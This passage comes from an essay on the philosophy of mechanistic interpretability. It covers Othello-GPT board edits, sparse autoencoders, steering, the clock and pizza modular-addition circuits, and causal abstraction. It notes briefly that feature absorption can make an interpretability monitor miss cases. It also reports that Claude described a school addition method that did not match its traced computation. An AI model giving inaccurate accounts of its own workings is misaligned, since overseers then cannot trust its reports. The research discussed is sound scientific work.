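| Flip a disc in small steps, boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results meet Freiesleben's condition on functional role and nearly meet Harding's condition on use. The rules of Othello determine the correct outcome of each edit, and the network produced that outcome almost every time. Because the legality of a move usually depends on several squares, an edit that scrambled the rest of the board would have caused many errors. The low error counts are therefore indirect evidence that the edits did not change the other squares.

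Li and colleagues had to repeat their edits across layers. In one case, they changed the disc on C4 in the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back. The change lasted only after they made the same edit in later layers. A researcher who had edited one layer and seen no effect might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use the board.

The evidence on error is less complete. After an edit, the activations stand for a disc that is not on the real board, and the network predicts moves that would be illegal in the real game. But the experimenters caused that mistake, and Harding's test begins with one of the network's own. Such mistakes are rare, and *How High Is 0.6?* reports 34 illegal predictions in 58,992 positions. They are more common just after a player has had to pass, where about 1.3 per cent of predictions are illegal. The list of moves does not mark passes, and a pass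 lets the same player move twice in a row, so a network that relied on counting odd and even moves could confuse "mine" with "yours". A researcher could correct the decoded board in those positions and see whether the predictions became legal.

### A board without a single procedure

The Othello network cannot follow a game as a person with a board does, by placing each disc and flipping the trapped ones before going on to the next move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, too few to apply the moves one after another. The network does have a separate direction for the discs that the latest move flipped, and subtracting this direction changes the predicted moves roughly as one would expect. People often say that the network has a "world model", but the phrase suggests the move-by-move method that the network cannot use.

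Researchers who traced the arithmetic found units that follow narrow rules. One unit in an early layer becomes active when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. Its output pushes the activations towards "B4, C4 and D4 are the opponent's". This output is sometimes wrong, because the unit responds to discs on those squares regardless of whose they are, and later layers then have to correct the result. The unit's rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. In the middle and later layers, hundreds of units each respond to a group of patterns that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network combines a large number of such rules, though they could not exclude a compact procedure alongside them.

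*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a follow-up, summarizes earlier work as showing a two-step process in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The endgame does not fit this order well. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut. But editing discs in the second half of the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network had not stopped using the board.

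The local rules do not count against the claim that the network represents the board, since many narrow rules can together produce an accurate board. But they make an accurate board weaker evidence that the network has learned the general rule for flipping discs. They also weaken the argument from the missing opening, because a large collection of local rules would work in unfamiliar games too. Nobody has yet described most of the rules, or how the network combines them when they disagree, so "updates its world model" is still a filler term for that part of the process.

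### Finding features in a language model

With Othello, researchers knew to test for the state of each of the 64 squares. A language model might represent almost anything, and nobody has a list of the concepts to test for. Most attempts to make one rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption described earlier that an activation vector is a sum with one direction for each concept present. There are far more concepts than units in a layer, so many researchers also think that the directions overlap slightly, which they call superposition.

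A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for these directions. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) contrasts it with a linear probe, which needs labelled examples of a property. The autoencoder receives only activations, and the aim is for each direction it learns to match one concept that people can recognize. It first calculates a strength aᵢ for every direction in its dictionary, and then uses those strengths to rebuild the original vector h:

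aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here eᵢ is the direction along which it measures h, bᵢ is a constant that sets a threshold, and dᵢ is the direction it adds back, which has length one. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second penalizes every strength above zero, so that the autoencoder uses only a few directions at a time. Researchers choose λ, the size of the penalty, and n, the number of directions, which can be in the millions.

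A layer with two units can hold three concepts in this way. Suppose the directions for "bridge", "dog" and "tax" are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the autoencoder measures along the same directions with no threshold. For the vector (2, 0), it measures 2, −1 and −1. It sets the negative values to 0, which leaves "bridge" with a strength of 2, and the copy is exact. But if a text concerns both a bridge and a dog, each with a strength of 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder then measures only 0.5 for each of the two concepts, and the copy is half as long as it should be, so superposition works best for concepts that seldom occur together.

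### How a feature gets its name

After training, a feature is identified only by a number, so a person or another language model reads the passages in which it is strongest and writes a short description of what they share. Researchers often score the description by asking a model to predict from it which new passages will activate the feature.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the company used an autoencoder to find a feature that was strongest in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. This is good evidence that the feature carries information about the bridge, and not just about an English phrase.

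Many feature names rest on less evidence. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages of a large collection, and researchers name it "Golden Gate Bridge" because the 20 passages in which it is strongest all mention that bridge. If most of the other 980 are about different bridges, the name is too narrow. If nearly all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge but the collection has 5,000 passages that do, the name is too broad, and the feature may respond only to advice for tourists. The top 20 passages can't reveal either error, so McDermott would have advised using a neutral label such as G0034 until someone had checked the rest of the collection.

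The features researchers find also depend on the size of the dictionary they choose. A small dictionary may have one feature for dogs where a larger one has separate features for poodles and terriers, which researchers call feature splitting. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that this is a problem only if we assume that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study the same animal as a system of organs or as a collection of cells, depending on what they want to explain. The paper also points out that "feature" can mean either the direction inside the network or the property of the input, so "the model has a bridge feature" may be a claim about either.

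Accepting several descriptions of a feature does not help when its name is wrong, as happens in feature absorption. Suppose the vector for a text about poodles contains a "dog" direction and a "poodle" direction, at right angles and each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder that used both would incur a penalty of 2λ. It could reconstruct the same vector with a single direction halfway between them, at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single direction, and the "dog" feature responds to other dogs but not to poodles. Someone who used it to monitor for dogs would miss the poodles, even though a probe could still find "dog" in the network's activations. Barez and colleagues list absorption and splitting among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features, features that are never active, and features that change when training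 is repeated from a different random start.

A high score for a description also doesn't mean that the network learned the concept. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that, in many settings, the feature descriptions scored about as well as those from trained models. This is probably because, as with probes on random networks, a feature can respond to a single word, such as "dog", without the network having learned anything about dogs. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every score with one from a random network and measuring how far features go beyond single words.

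### What steering shows

Templeton and colleagues also held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal strength, and Claude kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge. Changing activations to influence a model's output is called steering.

The steering result shows that the direction can affect what the model writes, and that the effect is related to the bridge, since a random push of the same size would be unlikely to produce fluent remarks about one landmark. But a direction that only made the words "Golden Gate" more likely to come next could have a similar effect if turned up far enough. The evidence against this simpler explanation comes from the photographs, not the steering.

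A direction can also have effects at ten times its usual strength that it doesn't have normally. Suppose the bridge direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a unit in a later layer detects talk of travel by measuring along (1, 0), staying at zero until the measurement exceeds 4. In ordinary text the bridge feature never goes above 2, so it adds at most 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the measurement. If nothing else adds much, the unit stays at zero. At a strength of 20, the feature adds 12 and the unit becomes active. Steering has then produced an effect that the feature never has on its own in ordinary text. Harding raises this worry about interventions in general, since an edit can move activations so far from their usual values that later layers behave strangely.

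To test whether Claude ordinarily uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature, researchers could set it to zero, ask what colour the bridge is, and see whether the answer got worse while answers about the Brooklyn Bridge stayed the same. They would need to compare the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size. If nothing changed, other features might have compensated, as later layers in the Othello network did when they restored the disc on C4. To test whether incorrect feature activations cause wrong answers, researchers could look for a question on which Claude confused the Golden Gate with another bridge, correct the features involved, and check whether the answer improved.

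Even these tests would be less exact than those on the Othello network. The rules of Othello determine every legal move on an altered board, but no rule specifies what a language model should write when it represents the Golden Gate Bridge slightly more strongly than usual.

### Who chases whom

Some of the strongest evidence from 2026 that language models use internal representations also casts doubt on the idea that these representations are simple lists of features. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding the directions for its three words, "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. The network could instead have separate features for cats as subject and cats as object, but 10,000 nouns in 10 positions would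 then need 100,000 features, and nothing would connect the two features for cats.

One proposal is that a network combines a vector for each word with a vector for its position by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Cats as subject then gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and dogs as object gives one with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding the tables gives rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Swapping the nouns gives (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences have different tables. The first column always holds the subject and the second the object. In a real network, a further step would stretch and rotate the table into an ordinary activation vector, so nobody could see the columns by looking at the numbers.

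McCoy and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the activations of seven language models. They then replaced a model's own vectors with ones calculated from the equation, and its behaviour changed little. This is a harder test than steering, because the calculated vector has to supply whatever the later layers need for the task. They could also predict the effects of edits to the vectors. When a model had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and they moved "clever" from the subject's position to the object's, the model behaved as if the lawyer had been the clever one. The equation also worked for combinations of word and position that were missing from the examples used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

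By Harding's standards this is good evidence of information and use, and the edited sentence shows what an error would look like. The fit varies between models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, a related study by one of the same researchers, found that such equations captured over 90 per cent of the variation in the vectors of models built to summarize sentences. For ordinary language models, it reported only that the figure was above 60 per cent. All the sentences in that study had the form "the actor will see the chef", and the researchers supplied the subject of each sentence to the equation in advance. The language models had to identify the subject without that help, and the equation does not describe how they did it.

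## What "process" and "compute" leave unsaid

People often say that a network "processes" a sentence or "computes" its subject when they cannot describe how the network identifies the subject. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) cites three questions that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio thought scientists should ask about such a system: what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry it out. Scientists call these Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementation levels.

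At the computational level, the office whose two clerks added 47 and 38 turns two numbers into their sum. The name is confusing because a description at this level leaves out how the computation is done. At the algorithmic level, the clerks add the digits column by column and carry the 1. Another office could compute the same function with a different algorithm, by starting at 47 and counting up 38 times. Owls and gerbils may likewise use different algorithms to locate sounds. At the implementation level, the parts could be clerks with a printed table, or a set of switches.

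"The office processes numbers" answers none of the three questions, since it would be just as true if the office multiplied the numbers or filed them. "The office computes the sum" is better because it names the function, so anyone who hears it can predict the answer, 85. But it doesn't help predict mistakes. Clerks who forget to carry will answer 75, while clerks who count and lose their place once will probably answer 84 or 86.

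### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Neuroscientists seldom know the right answers at all three levels, so they can't easily check whether their methods would find them. Jonas and Kording tried the methods on a processor chip that engineers understand completely, the one used in the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Jonas and Kording simulated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a behaviour of an animal. They could record every transistor at every moment and remove any one of them.

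The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and decodes it, which turns on the parts the instruction needs. For example, one instruction might turn on the arithmetic unit to add the numbers in two registers, which are small storage locations on the chip, and the next might send the result to memory. The arithmetic unit contains circuits that each add two binary digits, and a few transistors make up each part of those circuits.

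Neuroscientists often damage part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. When Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. By the usual reasoning, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is a "Donkey Kong transistor", and a writer might add that it processes Donkey Kong.

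That would be a mistake, because no transistor on the chip is specialized for a game. In binary, adding 1 and 1 produces a carry, but adding 1 and 0 does not. Suppose a transistor is needed only to pass on a carry, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games whose start-up involves that carry. Removing the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong from starting. An engineer who knew what the transistor did could predict that removing it would also disrupt an accounting program that needed the same carry, whereas someone who thought of it as the Donkey Kong transistor would expect that program to be fine.

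Recording from the transistors was also misleading. Some switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a neuron in the visual system might. Jonas and Kording examined five strongly tuned transistors and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one.

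Other methods got some things right. One tested whether activity in some regions of the chip predicted activity in others. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results, but missed an influence in the other direction. Another reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and found that some followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. A neuroscientist could fairly say that these patterns encoded those signals, but would still not know about the cycle of instructions.

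Jonas and Kording emphasize that a brain is not a processor, and methods that fail on one could succeed on the other. They also accept that removing parts of the chip would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum, instead of starting up a game. The study is therefore weak evidence against lesion experiments in general, but stronger evidence against the hope that more data will be enough, because the data on the chip were complete. Jonas and Kording suggest that a researcher who already understood binary numbers might find the adder by looking for it.

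### Adding on a circle

Researchers can do something similar with a small artificial network by training it on one kind of sum and looking for the algorithm it learns. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose modular addition, which works like a clock, where six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Addition modulo 7 uses the numbers 0 to 6 and starts again at 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 = 2.

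They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started to answer the others correctly too. Saying that the network "computes the sum modulo 113" describes this success but doesn't explain how it gets the answers right.

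Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. For addition modulo 7, the numbers are spaced around a circle in equal steps of w = 360° ÷ 7 ≈ 51.4°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which give the number's horizontal and vertical position on the circle.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |

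The next step is to add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 5 and 4, the cosine is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same point on the circle as 102.9°, so no separate step is needed to subtract 360°.

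The network then has to turn this point into an answer. It gives each candidate c a score:

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate. The neighbours of the right answer also score well on a single circle, so the network adds the scores from several circles with different steps. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 on the circle above and on a second one with steps twice as large.

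| Candidate | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer's lead over the nearest wrong answers grows from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on a circle, the network needs the extra circles much more, because if it used steps of a single place, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer.

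The evidence goes beyond the network's correct answers, which alone would support only a how-possibly model. Nanda and colleagues also looked at the weights that turn each number into a vector. As the number goes from 0 to 112, the entries of the vector could rise and fall in waves of 56 frequencies, but only six frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network mainly used five of them. The weights leading to the output consisted almost entirely of the cosines and sines of those five. The identity for the cosine also requires its two products in equal and opposite amounts, and for one frequency the measured amounts were 44.6 and −43.6.

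When they then removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network performed much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harming its performance. Its accuracy did not change when they replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 hidden units with simple formulas containing the products. The account is least detailed about the multiplication, because the evidence for that step comes largely from fitting formulas to the units.

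The account also let Nanda and colleagues track the five frequencies during training. They found that the circular method developed over thousands of passes while the network was still failing on new sums. The network's accuracy did not show this progress. The sudden improvement came when training removed what was left of the memorized answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

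### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can arrange numbers in a circle without adding their angles. They trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59, and both usually arranged the numbers in circles. One, a standard transformer, added the angles like the network above, a method they call the clock. The other had a fixed version of attention, the step that sets how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input. It used a different method, which they call the pizza.

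The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2, this midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70). The sums 0 + 2 and 6 + 3 also give 2, and their midpoints are (0.39, 0.49) and (−0.14, −0.17). All three midpoints are on one line through the centre of the circle. Each of the seven possible answers has its own line, and the lines divide the circle into slices. The network works out the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

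The two methods assign different scores to right answers:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, but the pizza method's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are, because a midpoint near the centre is hard to place in a slice. The score is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3. On a circle of twelve numbers the pizza method can fail completely, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Zhong and colleagues found that networks avoid this by combining several circles on which different pairs are opposite.

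When Zhong and colleagues limited the second network to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The choice of method also makes sense given the components available. The clock method has to multiply one input by the other, which attention makes possible. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which two ordinary units can compute, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). As the researchers gradually strengthened the attention step across a series of networks, the method changed quite abruptly from pizza to clock. Other networks did not arrange the numbers in circles at all.

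A probe would find the circle in both networks, so "it encodes numbers on a circle" is true of both but doesn't specify the algorithm. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them either, because both kinds of network can answer every sum correctly. The clock would be a how-possibly model of the pizza network, and it would seem rather convincing to anyone who hadn't checked the scores.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as two algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. This is compatible with the findings of Zhong and colleagues, because algorithms that differ in detail can share a more abstract description. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description.

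### How language models add

Large language models learn to add from text, along with everything else. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Nikankin and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark, as evidence that these models also place numbers on several circles at once, even for ordinary addition. The circles suit decimal numbers. For example, 14 and 24 have the same position on a circle that repeats every 10, so the position gives the last digit.

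In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features like those that sparse autoencoders find affect one another when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They found that the model uses parallel paths, including one that estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5. If the model is adding 36 and 59, and the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 while the second supplies a final 5, only 95 fits both.

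When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. This method works, but it does not match the paths that the researchers traced. One plausible reason is that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but learned to do them by whatever method gave the right next word. A model's own account of its method is therefore a how-possibly model that somebody has to check. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that the tracing reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

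*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) gives a more complete account of one sum in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and then turns 14 into February. It does the same with days of the week and hours of the day. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, which had made it seem likely that Llama would move six steps around the circle instead.

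The evidence comes from copying part of the model's activations from one question into another. When Feucht and colleagues copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Copying also helped them find the source of some mistakes. For example, Llama gave the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October, where the correct sum is 30. Across the month questions it got wrong, the copied activations still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly and gone wrong when it turned the sum into a month. The explanation "it computes the month" does not separate these two steps, so it would not have helped locate the mistake.

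Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 units in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's units. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other units in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86. The 28 units form groups, each of which handles one circle. For 18 + 4, the group for the circle that repeats every 5 numbers gives 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, and the group for the circle that repeats every 2 numbers gives "even". When the researchers switched off the two units for odd and even, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring number that was odd instead of even, or even instead of odd, such as 21 or 23 for this sum.

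Unlike the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed, these units have a role that explains the effect of removing them. But Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama turns 14 into "February". They use "maps" as a filler term for that step and list explaining it as future work. They also studied only one model, and others may do the sum differently.

### Could any network count as running any algorithm?

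The experiments on Llama rely on a theory called causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends as a way to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. The main condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

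L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change made inside the network. The map ω matches i with a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that changing the network, running it and translating the result give the same values as making the matching change to the algorithm and running it.

In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An algorithm for this could check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. Suppose the network sees two triangles on the left, and a circle and a square on the right. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". A researcher then replaces the part of the activations that supposedly stands for "the left pair matches" with the same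 part from a run in which the left pair did not match. With the same change, the algorithm would treat neither pair as matching and answer "yes". If the network nearly always gives the algorithm's answer after such swaps, the researcher concludes that it implements the algorithm.

The researcher still has to find the right part of the activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself reveal where the network represents each variable. In a network trained on the shapes task, no group of units matched the algorithm's variables, but researchers found matching parts after they rotated the activation space. They therefore had to decide which mappings between network and algorithm to allow.

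Philosophers worried about such mappings before these networks existed. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping counts, almost any object runs almost any program. Suppose a rock warms from 20 to 21 to 22 degrees while a program passes through three states. Someone could pair each temperature with a state and claim that the rock is running the program. David Chalmers replied that to run a program, a system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program, including what would have happened with other inputs. The rock fails this test, which causal abstraction makes precise.

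Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem returns if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. If a network solves a task and meets some fairly mild conditions, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a mapping under which the network implements that algorithm perfectly. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, every layer can lead to every output, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

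Roughly, if no two inputs produce the same activations, one could write a codebook that lists the input behind every activation vector. To carry out a swap, the mapping looks up the inputs, computes the algorithm's answer, and inserts a vector that makes the network give that answer. The network passes the test, but the mapping has carried out the algorithm's computation. Powerful probes raise a similar difficulty.

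Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice, even for networks that could not do the task. One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights gave the algorithm's answer after every swap. With a mapping that could only rotate the space of activations, success more closely followed the model's progress in learning the task.

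One response is to allow only simple mappings like these rotations, because later units can easily use information in this form. But nobody has shown that networks always store information so simply, and Geiger and colleagues mention a small network that stores sequences in a form no rotation can untangle. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case, and admit that they can't formally justify their own leaning toward simple mappings. Allowing only the identity mapping doesn't solve the problem either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, but not a useful one.

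Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that such a network implements the algorithm, but they deny that this always explains much. They think a good explanation should help people predict what a system will do with inputs they have not tried, and that a complicated mapping made to fit known cases is unlikely to do so. This reply makes "implements" almost as easy to apply as "processes", so a researcher who uses it also has to say what the mapping predicts.

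Requiring prediction does exclude some of the worst cases. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible mapping failed on sentences with names they had not used to fit it. The circles in Llama did better on a similar test. Feucht and colleagues located them using only ordinary sums such as 8 + 5, then used them to change the model's answers about months, which a codebook for ordinary sums would not have covered. For the question "What is four months after March?", where the sum is 7, they set the circles to 6 and expected "June" instead of "July". Such changes generally worked, though the researchers had to make them ten times stronger than the model's normal activations.

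## Whether a good explanation may leave the mechanism out

Feucht and colleagues explained how Llama adds 6 and 8 without describing the computer chips that did the arithmetic, and few readers will have missed them. But if researchers may leave out the chips, someone could ask why they may not leave out the circles as well and just say that Llama computes the sum. Defenders of psychology raise a similar objection to people who insist on mechanisms:

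1. Every explanation stops somewhere, so it contains some verbs that it does not explain.
2. An unexplained verb is therefore not a fault in itself.
3. Some psychological explanations that stop at verbs such as "represents" fully answer the questions psychologists ask.
4. So people who call these verbs filler terms are only asking for a different science, such as neuroscience.

Machamer and colleagues accept the first premise when they say that explanations "bottom out", and the second follows from it. The dispute is over the third premise. Even if it is true, the conclusion covers only explanations that answer their questions, so other sentences containing "represents" could still be empty.

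### Models whose parts are not in the brain

In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) defends the third premise with models of how people recognize and classify things. In one of them, ALCOVE, a person remembers individual examples of each category and compares new things with them. Attention determines how much each property counts in the comparison.

Suppose someone knows two mushrooms, a small red poisonous one and a large brown edible one, and now finds a large red one. It differs from the poisonous mushroom only in size and from the edible one only in colour. In a simplified version of the model, the similarity between two mushrooms is e^(−d), where d is the sum of their differences, each multiplied by the attention it receives. If each difference is 1 and both properties get an attention of 1, the new mushroom has a similarity of 0.37 to each of the others,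 and the person is equally likely to call it poisonous or edible. If attention to colour rises to 1.5 and attention to size falls to 0.5, the similarities become 0.61 to the poisonous mushroom and 0.22 to the edible one. The chance of calling it poisonous is then 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.22), or about 73 per cent.

An experimenter could test this by rewarding people for sorting by colour and then showing them the new mushroom. Neither the prediction nor the test requires knowing where the brain stores memories of mushrooms. Weiskopf doubts that there is one such place, since the memories may be spread over much of the cortex. He also doubts that attention acts at a particular spot, although the model's diagram suggests that it does. The "attentional gate" in the diagram stands for an effect that attention has on the comparison, whatever mechanism produces that effect.

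Another of Weiskopf's examples, JIM, recognizes objects by breaking them down into simple solids such as blocks and cones. Its designers needed the cells that respond to the same solid to fire together, so they connected them with infinitely fast links, which no brain could contain. Weiskopf calls the links a useful fiction, because distant brain areas do somehow synchronize their activity. JIM also needs an object's axes of symmetry, which it cannot work out, so the designers supply them by hand and say so.

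The attention weights are easier to defend than the links. Changing the weights changes what the model predicts people will do, and the prediction can be right. JIM would wrongly predict how recognition would suffer if signals between the cells were slower, because its links have no delay to lengthen. JIM may still help explain why people recognize an object when its size changes but do worse when the picture is rotated, since the model behaves the same way. It does not explain how cells come to fire together.

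### Are such models only sketches?

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, take the opposite view. They argue that functional analyses, which explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones, are mechanism sketches with some of the structure missing. Once someone fills in the structure, the analysis becomes an ordinary mechanistic explanation. According to Rumana's (2025) reconstruction of their argument in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, something has to carry out each activity, so a description of the activities alone leaves out part of what the behaviour depends on.

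Weiskopf replies that adding the missing parts improves a sketch, whereas adding detail to a model like ALCOVE would only produce a more detailed account of remembering, comparing and attending. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, likewise argues that psychological explanations can have force even when nobody knows anything about the neurons involved.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis finds three claims in Piccinini and Craver's position: that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind, that functional analysis is a form of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. Only the last claim threatens the third premise. A street map is a sketch of a city, but it can contain everything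 a visitor needs to reach the station.

Rumana discusses a case that the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used against Piccinini and Craver. In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits and then asked whether a test digit had been on it. They took as long to answer when the digit had been on the list as when it had not. Suppose the list has five digits and checking each one takes 40 milliseconds. People who stopped at a match would need three checks on average (120 milliseconds) when the digit was on the list and five checks (200 milliseconds) when it was not. People who always checked the whole list would need 200 milliseconds either way. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list.

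This explains why the times were equal instead of different, and describing neurons would not improve the answer. Rumana agrees, but thinks Piccinini and Craver are right about another kind of question. An answer that covers everything that made a difference to one person's response on one occasion has to include the neurons. The third premise is therefore true of some questions. Sternberg's explanation is also less specific than it may sound, because people who compared all five digits at once and waited for every comparison to finish could also produce equal times.

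### Saying why without saying how

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that neuroscientists give explanations that leave out the mechanism. Her examples come from research on efficient coding, the idea that neurons' responses carry as much information as limited resources allow.

Suppose an animal in a dim forest has a noise-free neuron with only four distinguishable responses to light. If the range of brightness is divided into four equal bands, half of what the animal sees falls in the darkest band, a quarter in the next and an eighth in each of the other two. A neuron with one response for each band carries 1.75 bits about the brightness. If it divides the darker light more finely, so that it gives each response a quarter of the time, it carries 2 bits, the most that four responses allow. Efficient coding explains why the neuron is most sensitive to differences in dim light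 without explaining how the cell produces its responses. It also predicts that a similar neuron in a desert animal would divide the range differently.

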